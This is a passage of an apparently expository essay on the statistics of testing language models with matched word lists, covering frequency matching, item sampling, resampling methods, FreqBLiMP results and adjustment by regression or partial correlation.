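The first two rows have the same imbalance, but one passes and the other fails. The lists with the smallest imbalance fail. The two thunder pairs would pass easily, with a p-value of 0.61, although their standardised difference is 0.59.

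*Tracking novel visual word learning via different methods* (2025) still uses p-values to show that its two lists of 16 rare French words are comparable, including a p-value of 0.096 for the number of syllables. If that figure comes from an ordinary t-test, the lists' average syllable counts differ by about 0.6 standard deviations. The difference probably did little harm, because half of the participants trained on each word with one method and the rest trained on it with the other.

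P-values are less of a problem for ranking word lists than for deciding whether lists are matched, with 0.05 as the pass mark. *A new tool for equating lexical stimuli across experimental conditions* (Lintz, Lim and Johnson, 2021) presents a program called LIBRA, which, according to Niemensivu, uses p-values from t-tests to decide which lists are better. When the number of words is fixed, a higher p-value goes with a smaller standardised difference, so the ranking is sound.

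No particular standardised difference guarantees a fair test. Close matching also narrows the spread within each list, so the same raw difference looks larger once standardised, as in the thunder pairs. It helps to report the raw difference too and compare it with the model's scores. A 35% advantage from frequency is trivial if the model typically gives the sensible ending 100 times the probability of the odd one, but it could account for most of the result if the ratio is typically 1.5. Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching words as closely as is reasonable, describing the remaining differences, including those differences in the final analysis and using larger samples.

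### Too few words

An old complaint about matching is that it leaves too few usable words. Cutler (1981) asked in the subtitle of *Making up materials is a confounded nuisance* whether psycholinguists would be able to run any experiments at all by 1990. Hutchison and colleagues cite her on the difficulty of finding words that differ in only one respect. They list eight other properties that affect how quickly people recognise a word, including concreteness and the regularity of its spelling, and they expect researchers to discover more. In the LexOPS example, the program had only two properties to control and still found at most about 104 words per condition in its very large collection.

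Some of those properties matter less when testing a model. A model that only processes text doesn't need to pronounce words, so irregular spelling should not slow it down. But it can still slow down people who take the same test, so a study of agreement between models and people has to account for it.

Another reply is to let each word serve as its own control, as the targets do in EWoK. "Warthog" is the right ending for "The thunder frightened the ..." and "crumpet" is the right one for "She buttered the ...". Each word is also the wrong ending for the other sentence. The combined score is

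[log P(warthog | frightened) − log P(crumpet | frightened)] + [log P(crumpet | buttered) − log P(warthog | buttered)]

Reusing the same words cancels out each word's overall frequency, whichever two words are chosen, so "bedroom" and "doorkeeper" could be put back into the test. Hutchison and colleagues note that priming researchers have traditionally worried little about matching because they reuse their target words in this way. But matching matters again when researchers compare kinds of item, for instance to see whether a model knows more about animals than about tools. Reusing words also doesn't remove the effects of semantic association, which remain in EWoK.

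### Unusual survivors

The words that remain may also be poor examples of their categories. If the names of living things tend to be more common than those of lifeless ones, matching on frequency will select the rarer living things and the more common lifeless ones. A good score on words like "warthog" and "crumpet" is then weak evidence of how well a model would do on "dog" and "bread". Matching on association can distort the test further. If an object's name is as strongly associated with "cure" and "disease" as "doctor" is, the object is likely to be medical, so the test covers only a small part of what people know about who can discover things.

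LexOPS can plot the chosen words against the candidates it left out, to show how unusual the chosen words are on each property. Plotting doesn't remove the distortion, but a researcher can then loosen the matching tolerances and account for the remaining differences in the analysis, or make a narrower claim. A study could reasonably conclude, for example, that a model distinguishes living from lifeless things among moderately rare nouns.

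Selection can also affect how people respond. Balota, Yap and colleagues warn in *Megastudies* that filling a list with words chosen for one property may change that property's effect. Participants who see one impossible but closely related ending after another may start to watch for them. A model that gets each item separately can't do this, so human-model agreement could fall for reasons unrelated to concepts. Ordinary filler sentences between the items would make the pattern harder to spot.

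### Noisy measures

Matching works on measured values, and these contain errors. If the two categories differ on average, part of the true difference will remain even when the measured values are identical. Suppose living things have an average true Zipf value of 3.5 and lifeless things one of 2.5, and the measure has a reliability of 0.8 within each category, meaning that 80% of the variance is real. Among words that measure exactly 3.0, the living ones are below their category's average, partly because of bad luck in the count. The best estimate of a word's true value moves it back towards that average:

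living: 3.5 + 0.8 × (3.0 − 3.5) = 3.1

lifeless: 2.5 + 0.8 × (3.0 − 2.5) = 2.9

A difference of 0.2 remains between words that look perfectly matched. In general, this remaining difference is (1 − reliability) × the true difference between the category averages. Stricter tolerances and longer lists do not reduce it.

Better frequency counts help in matching words, but two words with equal counts may still differ in how well people know them. *How adults' experience with words changes over time* (2025) reviews evidence that people's ratings of how familiar a word is predict their reading speed beyond what its frequency in print predicts. In one experiment, frequency no longer affected how long readers looked at a word once the researchers controlled for familiarity. Better frequency counts reduced the separate effect of familiarity in one later study but did not remove it in another.

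The problem is probably worse for association, since measures of it disagree about which words are related. If a measure has a reliability of 0.5 for the kind of association that influences a model, half of the original difference remains after words are matched perfectly on that measure. Researchers can reduce the remaining difference by matching on more than one measure, or by choosing categories that already differ little. In a crossed design, if association favours the wrong answer on an item more strongly than measured, the item is harder than it looks, and a correct answer is better evidence of reasoning.

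### Experimenters' choices

Even a well-matched list may contain words that a researcher picked because they would produce the expected result. Hutchison and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Forster in 2000, in which he showed experts on word recognition pairs of words matched for frequency and length and asked which one people would recognise faster. The experts could predict the answer. A researcher with this intuition can bias a list without meaning to.

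The temptation to choose items by their results is greater with language models, because testing a candidate item takes a fraction of a second. A researcher who tries items on a model and keeps the interesting ones has selected for the result, even if the items are well matched. Depending on the researcher's view of the model, the items kept may be those it gets wrong or those it gets right.

The usual remedy is to fix the rules before seeing any results and let a program choose at random among the words that meet them. The procedure in *Using Monte-Carlo simulation to test predictions about the time-course* (2024), for example, draws a word at random from one group and pairs it with the best match in the other. If researchers publish the code and the random seed, others can reproduce the list exactly, or change the seed to generate a new list under the same rules. The researcher still chooses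 the tolerances, the source of the frequency counts and the measure of association, and some combinations of these will favour a preferred answer more than others.

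## Does the result depend on which words were drawn?

A model may score differently on a word list drawn with another random seed. The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. He argued that the words in an experiment are a sample from a language, just as the participants are a sample from a population, so a result for one list may not hold for another.

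Clark illustrated the argument with a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman, which Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell in *Can We Count on LLMs?* Two researchers want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better, for example in spelling, when in fact there is no difference. Each researcher draws one list of nouns and verbs and tests it on many people. One happens to draw easy nouns and the other easy verbs, so they find significant differences in opposite directions. Both would probably get the same result again with new participants and the same words, because the differences are real for their lists but don't hold for nouns and verbs in general.

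### How much the error overstates certainty

Suppose 100 people rate ten sentences about animals and ten about tools, and the two kinds of sentence do not differ on average. Each rating varies around its sentence's true average with a standard deviation of 1, and the true averages vary from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the two group averages then has two sources of variance:

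from the ratings: 2 × 1² / (10 × 100) = 0.002

from the sentences: 2 × 0.5² / 10 = 0.05

An analysis that treats the sentences as fixed leaves out the second line and gives a margin of error of ±0.09, when the correct margin is ±0.45. As a result, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 70% of the time. Recruiting 400 people raises that rate to about 85%, because extra ratings shrink only the first line. Using 40 sentences of each kind would halve the correct margin.

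These figures are invented, but errors of this size do occur. Forster and Dickinson (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, 1976) found in simulations that false alarms can, in extreme cases, be at least ten times as common as intended. Westfall, Nichols and colleagues (*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, 2017) reanalysed several brain-imaging datasets and found that ignoring variation between stimuli had inflated most of the test statistics by 50% to 200%. They also point out that the usual analysis is correct if every participant sees a different set of stimuli. In a concept test, a researcher could do this by drawing a new matched list for each person.

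The choice of words matters even more in tests of a language model, because the model gives a sentence the same log probability every time. Running the same sentence 100 times adds no information, so the items are the main thing left to sample. Chat models, however, usually add some randomness to their answers, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against the similar mistake of treating one output as typical of a prompt.

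Ball and colleagues showed that the choice of words can matter even in a counting task, where their meaning seems irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word occurred in a list of 20, using 500 random lists. It was right 48.2% of the time when the lists contained "mango" and "peach", and 29.6% when they contained "airedale" and "aspidistra". The usual margin of error for the first figure is ±4.4 points, but Ball and colleagues call such a margin a lower bound because it covers the random order of the list and not the choice of words or the phrasing of the question. The second pair of words is also rarer and probably takes more tokens, so frequency or length may explain the gap. On lists of ten, the scores were 89.0% and 91.2%, a difference within chance variation. Newer models are much better at counting, but a margin of error calculated this way would still omit the effects of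 word choice and phrasing.

### Four kinds of resampling

Researchers use the word "resampling" for at least four procedures, which answer different questions.

| Procedure | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matched draws | The whole word list | Would another list chosen by the same rules give the same result? |
| Refilled templates | The content words in a fixed sentence pattern | Does the result hold for other words in that pattern? |
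| Bootstrap over items | How often each tested item counts | How uncertain is the result, given how much the items vary? |
| Permutation within groups | The condition labels | Could a difference this large arise by chance among similar words? |

**Repeated matched draws** extend the matching procedure from one list to many:

1. Fix the pool of words, the tolerances, the length of the list and the measure of success before seeing any results.
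2. Record the model's score for every word in the pool.
3. Draw a matched list at random.
4. Calculate the result for that list.
5. Repeat the draw and the calculation, say 1,000 times, and report the median result and the range that contains the middle 95%.

Suppose a pool has six matched pairs for "The thunder frightened the ...", each with a living and a lifeless ending. The model's gaps, the log probability of the living ending minus that of the lifeless one, are 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.2. Of the 20 possible lists of three pairs, the model scores 100% on four, 67% on twelve and 33% on four, so a researcher who drew only one list could accurately report any of these three figures.

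The range of results is too narrow if each list uses most of the pool. If each list took 80 of the roughly 104 words per condition in the LexOPS example, the lists would overlap so much that their results would vary only about half as much as results from entirely new words. Lists that used the whole pool would all give the same result, even though new words might give a different one.

**Refilled templates** keep the sentence pattern and change the words in it, as in the five versions of each EWoK template. The right answer has to stay the same, which a person may need to check. Replacing "glass" with "cushion" in a scenario about something falling off a table changes what should happen, so the model would be right to change its answer.

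**The bootstrap** needs no new words. A program draws six gaps with replacement from the six above, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all, and averages them. Over many repetitions, these averages have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The original average is 0.52, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 1.4. This interval includes zero, so six pairs are too few to show that the model prefers living endings. The method assumes that the tested items represent the words of interest, and it can't show how the model would do on kinds of words that weren't tested.

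Items from the same template are not independent, so the program should draw whole templates. Suppose a test has 880 templates in five versions each, and a model gets 73% of the 4,400 items right. Treating all the items as independent gives a margin of ±1.3 points. If the model always gets all five versions of a template right or all five wrong, there are only 880 independent results, and the margin is ±2.9 points.

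**Permutation within groups** compares the result with chance while holding the word properties roughly constant:

1. Calculate the difference between the conditions in the model's average score.
2. Sort the words into groups with similar frequency, length and association with the context.
3. Shuffle the condition labels within each group, keeping the number of each label the same.
4. Calculate the difference again with the shuffled labels.
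5. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one, counting the real arrangement as one of them.

In this invented example, the scores are log probabilities of 12 endings of equal length and association, and the groups differ only in frequency.

| Group | Living | Lifeless |
|---|---|---|
| Common words | −4.0, −4.3, −4.5, −4.7, −5.0 | −4.4 |
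| Rare words | −8.5 | −8.0, −8.2, −8.4, −8.7, −9.0 |

Living endings score 2.6 higher on average. If the program shuffles all 12 labels, only 24 of the 924 possible arrangements give a difference at least that large, so p = 0.03 and the model seems to favour living things. If it shuffles labels only within the groups, 23 of the 36 possible arrangements do, so p = 0.64. The apparent preference came from the living words being more common.

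The groups have to be narrow, or differences in frequency will remain within them. But five bands for each of three properties would make 125 groups, and a group with words from only one condition contributes nothing to the test. Matched pairs are the narrowest groups. With matched pairs, the program swaps the labels within each pair. Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/32, or about 0.03.

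### Redrawing the words of a grammar test

The most thorough recent example of refilled templates is *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026), a test of grammar. It is based on BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which covers 67 contrasts in English, such as "Victoria finds this book" against "Victoria finds these book", and uses mostly common words. *FreqBLiMP* regenerates all 67 contrasts with common words (Zipf 3.5 to 5.5), rare words (2.4 to 3.2) and very rare words (1.2 to 2.2). It has 1,000 pairs for each contrast in each range, 201,000 in all. Only the nouns, verbs and adjectives were changed. The program that generated the pairs also needed information about each new word, such as whether a verb takes an object, to keep the correct sentence grammatical.

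The tests covered seven base models with roughly 4 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, and three versions trained to follow instructions. From the most common words to the rarest, the average log probability per word in the sentences fell by 2.58, which is a drop in probability by a factor of about 13. But accuracy in the base models fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare range, because rarity lowered the scores of both sentences in a pair by similar amounts.

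Accuracy varies widely between contrasts, which the overall average does not show. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of six base models when White and Arase asked whether each sentence was grammatical and compared the probabilities of "Yes".

| Contrast | Example (right / wrong) | Common | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive verbs | These enterprisers were lugged / lolled by the gasman. | 91.4 | 76.2 |
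| Verbs without an object | Shysters thieve / chasten. | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| "This" and "these" (eight contrasts) | The jockeys antagonize this / these reformist. | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Verb agreement across a clause | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes / chafe. | 82.3 | 87.3 |

The models did worse when the answer depends on a fact about a particular word, such as that "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not. Accuracy fell most, from 90.5% to 72.6%, on pairs that require knowing a noun's gender, such as that a bhikkhuni (a Buddhist nun) is a woman. On contrasts marked by a word's ending, accuracy stayed about the same, and on some it improved. White and Arase suggest that common words can mislead the models. For example, in a sentence about a lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants, the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb, whereas very rare nouns don't form familiar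 sequences.

The scoring method also affected which contrasts seemed fragile. When scored by sentence log probability, the same six models' accuracy on verbs without an object fell by less than two points, but it was only 67% even with common words.

Rare words also take more tokens. Sentences averaged about eight words in every frequency range, but their average length in tokens rose from 9.7 with common words to 14.0 with very rare ones. When White and Arase compared only pairs with similar token counts, the average fall in accuracy, measured by log probability, grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points, so the extra tokens do not explain the fall, though this check kept only a third of the pairs. Familiar word combinations do not explain much either. The share of combinations, such as a verb and its object, that never occur in a large collection of American English rose from 18% to 86%, while accuracy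 fell by the same 1.5 points.

Some of the decline comes from the items themselves. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 contrasts. On eight contrasts chosen because models had declined on them, the speakers picked the right sentence in 97.7% of the pairs they could decide with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones. The share they could not decide rose from 16% to 33%, and they gave unknown words as a reason for over half of their undecided responses in the very rare range. On three stable contrasts, they scored 98.4% in both ranges. The models' decline on the eight contrasts fell from 6.7 to 4.2 points when only pairs that at least two of the three speakers had judged as intended were kept.

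The way researchers redraw the words can matter more than the words' frequency. In an earlier version from March 2026, *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase replaced words inside existing BLiMP sentences. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.7% on the originals, 72.5% with common replacements and 70.8% with very rare ones, so most of the loss came from the replacement itself, perhaps because it produced odd sentences. The same model scored 75.7% on the later version's newly generated sentences with common words. The two versions also differ in which contrasts are fragile. Agreement with "this" and "these" had the largest fall in March, at 3.6 points, but rose by 0.7 points in the later version, although most of the models were different. It is safer to compare redrawn sets with each other than with the original test.

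A few contrasts also had too few suitable words. For some constructions with verbs like "seem", the program had to use the nearest words it could find, and none of the critical words in the right sentences were in the very rare range. The frequencies come from general word counts, not from the models' training text.

FreqBLiMP tests grammar, so it demonstrates a method but is not evidence about concepts. A concept test with rare words would also need to check that the model knows what the words mean. A model that gets "bhikkhuni" wrong may have a good concept of a woman but not know the word.

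### Invented words

A newly invented word has no frequency and no associations of its own, so it controls for both. Well-known examples such as "wug" and "dax" no longer do, because researchers have been writing about them for decades. The model has no stored knowledge of a new word, so the test has to supply the facts, and it then measures whether the model can apply what it has just read. Linking the invented word to a real one, as COMPS does, brings back both stored knowledge and the real word's associations.

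Invented words also change the tokens the model receives. In Italian examples from *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", a real Italian ending that means "small". It splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which suggests a meaning. The pieces have frequencies and associations even though the whole word has none, so two invented words can differ in the properties they were meant to remove.

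People find meaning in invented words too, but apparently not the same meaning as models. Chen and colleagues used data from 60 Italian speakers who chose, for each of 50 items, which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real one. People's choices were fairly consistent. Those of one random half of the participants correlated at about 0.85 with those of the other half, compared with about zero with shuffled labels. A simple program that builds word vectors from short strings of letters matched individual choices 66% of the time. Five language models, each with two prompts, matched them 49% to 59% of the time, and only one of the ten results was clearly above chance. When the options were real words and the target was invented, the models matched people's choices 44% to 60% of the time, and five results were clearly above chance.

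The comparison favours the letter-based program, because the original researchers had used it to choose the items. The models' answers were also unstable. Depending on the prompt and the experiment, o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs on 16% to 32% of items, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The study still gives reason for caution in work on human-model agreement, because an invented word that is neutral for a model may not be neutral for people. Low agreement on such items could therefore reflect the sound or spelling of the words.

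Invented words are also a sample, and one set can be harder than another. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared people and models on the forms of invented words in several languages. The analysis treated the items as a sample and found no significant difference between people and the best model. English scored lowest, and the paper acknowledges that difficult English items may have contributed. To guard against this, a researcher can invent many words, check their token counts in each model and use each word equally often in right and wrong answers.

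### When the whole pool shares the confound

Resampling shows how much a result varies within a pool of words. If every word in the pool shares a confound, every draw repeats it. The models that Michaelov and colleagues tested almost always preferred endings like "doctor" to ones like "stamp". They would score near 100% on each of a thousand lists of such pairs, because the correct ending is also the more strongly associated one in almost every pair. The narrow range of scores would look like strong evidence, even though the same models usually fail when the choice is between "guest" and "medication".

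Drawing more words makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. The bootstrap has the same limitation, since it reuses the same items. Permutation within groups can remove a shared confound, but only if the researcher has measured it and the pool contains words from both conditions at similar levels of the confound. If every possible ending is more closely associated with its context than every impossible one, no group contains both kinds, so there is nothing to shuffle. The researcher then has to find different words, such as impossible endings that are closely related to the context.

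## Can statistical adjustment remove what matching leaves?

Matched words still differ slightly in frequency, length and association, and sampling more words from the same pool can't remove a difference found throughout it. In statistical adjustment, the researcher estimates after the test how strongly a word property affects the scores, subtracts that effect and examines what is left. This allows the researcher to use words that matching would reject, but it requires an accurate measure of the property and a correct assumption about the form of its effect.

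### Regression

Regression suits a test with many items, several models and several word properties. For model m and item i, the equation might be

gap(m, i) = b0 + b1 × people's gap(i) + b2 × frequency difference(i) + b3 × length difference(i) + b4 × association difference(i) + u(m) + w(i) + error

Each gap or difference is the right ending's value minus the wrong ending's value. The coefficient of interest, b1, estimates how much the model's gap grows with people's gap among items that have the same differences in frequency, length and association.

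The random effect u(m) allows some models to have larger gaps than others across all items, and the random effect w(i) allows an item to be easier or harder for every model for reasons the predictors miss. Without w(i), the regression would treat 42 models' results on one item as 42 independent pieces of evidence, which is a version of the mistake Clark described. Studdiford and Lupyan mention random effects for models but not for scenarios. The small standard error of their slope (0.003, for a slope of 0.026) is therefore better evidence that the models resemble one another than that the slope would hold for new scenarios.

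Leaving out an important predictor can reverse the sign of a coefficient. In EWoK, the coefficient for word frequency changed sign when the regression included the domain.

Researchers can also use the difference between the model's score and the human score as the outcome variable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) does this with simulated ratings of how appropriate language learners' requests are. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human ratings and at 0.56 with the model's. For each standard deviation increase in length, the model's rating rose by 0.23 scale points more than the human rating. The simulation had this bias built in, and earlier checks, including one for agreement, had missed it. Longer requests may really be more polite, so it makes sense to test only whether the model favors length more than people do.

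Chen and colleagues tested whether differences in length, spelling and, where the options were real words, frequency predicted when a language model would make the same choice as a person. None did so consistently. But in most of these tests, the models agreed with people only about as often as expected by chance, so there was little agreement beyond chance to explain.

It is hard to predict how much an adjustment will change a result. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, used 12 language models to measure whether words are associated more with men or with women. Words with more male associations tended to be less concrete, with an average correlation of −0.085 for single words. After they controlled for frequency, length and six other properties, the average coefficient was −0.099, so the controls explained none of the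 relation. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of the component words explained about half of the relation. Adjustment can also lose words. The adjusted analysis of single words covered only about 13,000 of the nearly 40,000 words, presumably because many lacked a value for at least one property.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation is simpler and suits a single model with one score per item. It estimates how closely people's scores (p) and the model's scores (m) would agree if frequency (f) did not vary:

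r(p, m | f) = (r(p, m) − r(p, f) × r(m, f)) / √((1 − r(p, f)²) × (1 − r(m, f)²))

Suppose people and the model correlate at 0.60, people's scores correlate with frequency at 0.50 and the model's correlate with it at 0.70. If frequency were the only link between people and the model, we would expect them to correlate at 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. The formula subtracts this and rescales the rest:

(0.60 − 0.35) / √(0.75 × 0.51) = 0.25 / 0.618 = 0.40

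We would get the same figure by using a straight line to predict each set of scores from frequency, subtracting the predictions from the scores, and correlating the two sets of differences (the residuals).

This calculation treats the frequency measure as exact. Suppose instead that its reliability is 0.80. Noise weakens both correlations with frequency, so the formula subtracts too little. To correct for this, we divide each of them by √0.80, which raises them to 0.559 and 0.783. Then

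(0.60 − 0.559 × 0.783) / √((1 − 0.559²) × (1 − 0.783²)) = 0.31

The result is sensitive to the reliability we assume:

| Assumed reliability of the frequency measure | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 |

At a reliability of about 0.58, nothing is left. Reliability in this table depends both on how repeatable the counts are and on how well they reflect how often each word appeared in a model's training data. Counts from a huge collection of subtitles may be almost perfectly repeatable and still be a poor guide to frequency in the training data.

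### How a noisy control creates false findings

Westfall and Yarkoni's *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016) illustrates the problem with a simulation of 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, with no other link between the two. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a highly significant correlation of 0.33. The false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

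The same can happen in a concept test. Suppose people's scores correlate with true frequency at 0.50 and a model's at 0.70, and the two sets of scores have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.35, and a perfect control for frequency would reduce this to zero. A control with a reliability of 0.80 leaves a correlation of 0.10, and one with a reliability of 0.40 leaves 0.25.

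More items make the mistake more likely. With 100 items, a false correlation of 0.10 would be statistically significant about 17% of the time. With 1,000 items, it would be significant about 89% of the time, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern across a range of settings. The rate of false findings should have been 5%, but with a reliability of 0.80 it was 9% for 300 observations with moderately strong correlations, and 25% for 30,000 observations with much weaker correlations. This is a particular risk for tests of language models, because a program can generate thousands of items from templates.

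They also reported that false findings are most common when reliability is moderate. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, showed that this pattern came from giving the predictor and the control the same reliability. An extremely noisy predictor can't correlate with anything, even falsely. When the predictor is exact and only the control is noisy, a less reliable control always leaves more of the false correlation. Concept tests are closer to this second case, since a model gives the same sentence the same log probability every time.

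Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true value of a property as unobserved and each measurement as that value plus error. If a researcher has several frequency counts for each word, the model can estimate their reliability from how well they agree. This estimate will be too high if the counts share errors, as counts from similar collections of text may. With only one count, the researcher can try a range of reliabilities, as in the table above, and report where the conclusion changes.

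Accounting for noise in the control measure requires more data. Westfall and Yarkoni estimate that, when the confound is strong, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 in 80% of studies takes about 200 observations with a perfectly reliable control, 400 with a reliability of 0.80 and 2,300 with a reliability of 0.40. By that estimate, Studdiford and Lupyan's 433 scenarios would be enough if the measure of association had a reliability of 0.80, but far too few if its reliability were 0.40.

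Weak controls have misled researchers. *Controlling for confounds in online measures of sentence complexity* (van Schijndel, 2015) recounts a dispute about whether reading times reflect the nested structure of sentences or only the sequence of words. In 2011, Frank and Bod compared a network that processes words in sequence with a grammar that builds nested phrases, controlling for word length, position in the sentence, and the frequency of single words and word pairs. Adding the network to the grammar improved predictions of reading time, but adding the grammar to the network did not. Fossum and Levy reproduced this result in 2012, but when they used better frequency counts, based on more data, adding the network no longer helped. Van Schijndel later controlled for the frequency of sequences of up to five words and found that nested structure still helped predict reading times.

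### Removing a property from word vectors

Some studies compare how people and models organise words, rather than comparing their answers. In these studies, a researcher can remove a property from the model's word vectors before measuring agreement. The researcher fits a regression on a large set of training words to predict each number in a word's vector from the property, then subtracts the predicted vector from the actual one and keeps the remainder.

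Suppose each vector has two numbers and, in the regression, the first rises by 0.4 and the second falls by 0.1 for each point above 4 on the Zipf scale. The vectors below are invented.

| Word | Zipf | Vector | Predicted from frequency | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | 5 | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.1) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| doorkeeper | 2 | (−0.2, 0.5) | (−0.8, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3) |

The cosine between the original vectors is −0.06, so the words look unrelated, but the cosine between the remainders is 0.98. The words looked different almost entirely because one is common and the other is rare.

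Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, used this method to find out which properties contribute to human-model agreement about the similarity of words. They were mainly interested in concreteness, the extent to which a word refers to something people can perceive. They chose 40 German nouns from a single cluster of related words:

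- eight concrete and eight abstract nouns, matched on frequency, length and similarity of spelling to other words
- eight frequent and eight infrequent nouns, matched on concreteness, length and spelling similarity
- eight nouns from the centre of the cluster

Forty nouns make 9,880 possible sets of three. The 40 participants each picked the odd one out in 247 sets, so each set was judged by only one person. If someone picked "face" from "body", "face" and "figure", that counted toward the similarity of "body" and "figure". Each pair of words appeared in 38 sets, and its similarity was the share of those sets in which the participant picked the third word.

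The five models were German versions of fastText, word2vec, GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, all old by current standards. For each model, Iaia and colleagues calculated the cosine distance between every pair of words, then correlated these distances with people's distances and with differences in each word property.

| Model | People's similarity judgments | Concreteness | Frequency | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
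| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

They then removed one property at a time using ridge regression, which keeps the estimated effects from growing too large. Removing concreteness reduced agreement with people in all five models, by 20.6% on average and by 26% in word2vec. Removing length had a significant effect only in word2vec, removing frequency only in BERT large, and removing spelling similarity only in the two BERT models, and these effects were all below 7.6%.

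About four fifths of the original agreement remained after concreteness was removed, so most of it came from something else. Concreteness is part of what a word means, so removing it from a concept test could be over-control. It is also hard to separate from other aspects of meaning. For these 40 words, it correlated at 0.93 with how easily people can picture what a word refers to, and removing that property significantly changed agreement in four of the five models.

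The small effects of frequency and length are weak evidence that these properties don't matter, because the design restricted how much they varied. All the nouns had between five and nine letters. The set included both frequent and infrequent words, but Iaia and colleagues note that its frequency range was narrower than in ordinary text. A narrow range weakens correlations. For example, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.28 if the spread of one variable is halved and the underlying relation stays the same.

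The effect of adjustment also depends on the task. Once the researchers controlled for concreteness, people's choices showed no relation to frequency, length or spelling, so these properties are unlikely to have produced agreement between people and models. In a test scored by log probability, frequency is part of the model's score by definition. If people also prefer common words, adjusting for frequency could have a much larger effect.

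The p-values also appear to be calculated as if the 780 pairs of words were independent, although they come from only 40 words. The method removes only linear effects, so any nonlinear effect of frequency would remain in the vectors.

### Correlated properties

Common words tend to be short, and people learn them early. When two predictors are closely correlated, their effects are hard to separate in a regression. If they correlate at 0.9, the standard errors of their coefficients are about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. A small change in the items may then shift the apparent effect from one property to the other.

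Because word frequency and word length are correlated, a regression may divide their joint effect between them badly. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know which matters more, but less so for one who only wants to remove both, because the regression can still estimate the joint effect well. The estimate of human-model agreement becomes imprecise only if the word properties together closely predict people's scores. More data won't solve that problem unless it includes items for which people's judgments differ from what the word properties predict, as in a crossed design.

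A researcher who has many properties to control for can combine those that vary together into fewer predictors. Yang and colleagues reduced 106 properties of 13,850 English words to eight factors. One combines frequency counts from several collections with the age at which people learn a word and the variety of contexts in which it occurs. Another combines length with how many words have a similar spelling or sound. The eight factors explain only 57% of the variance in the original properties, so a confound could remain in the other 43%. They also describe words in isolation, so a researcher would still have to measure each word's association with its sentence.

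Word frequency can also affect measures of association. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that cosine underestimates how similar common words are. Frequency alone did not explain people's similarity ratings, but it had a positive effect in a regression that included cosine, because it compensated for this underestimate. Researchers who use cosine to control for association should therefore include frequency as well, but they shouldn't interpret its coefficient as the effect of frequency on people's judgments.

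### Curved effects

The difference between a very rare word and a fairly rare one may matter more than the difference between two common ones. A straight line can't represent this. Suppose that people's scores and a model's scores both depend on frequency alone, in exactly the same way:

| Zipf | Score | Straight-line prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
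| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The residuals are the same for people and the model, so their partial correlation is 1. A researcher might conclude that agreement is perfect after controlling for frequency, even though frequency explains all of the agreement.

Generalized additive models estimate the shape of a variable's effect from the data by fitting a smooth curve. With few items, the curve can also fit noise, so it is safer to test how well it predicts items not used to fit it. A cruder check is to repeat the analysis within narrow bands of frequency. Guilbeault and Desikan divided their words into fifths by frequency, and the relation between maleness and abstractness remained in each fifth. This check assumes little about the shape of the effect, although frequency still varies somewhat within each band.

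### Choosing a frequency count

*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) compared word frequencies from a standard list with frequencies estimated from a language model. Its example is "The soup was seasoned with", followed by "salt" or "coriander". Less probable words have higher surprisal.

| | salt | coriander |
|---|---|---|
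| Surprisal in context | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Surprisal from frequency alone, word list | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| Surprisal from frequency alone, model | 19.6 | 31.5 |
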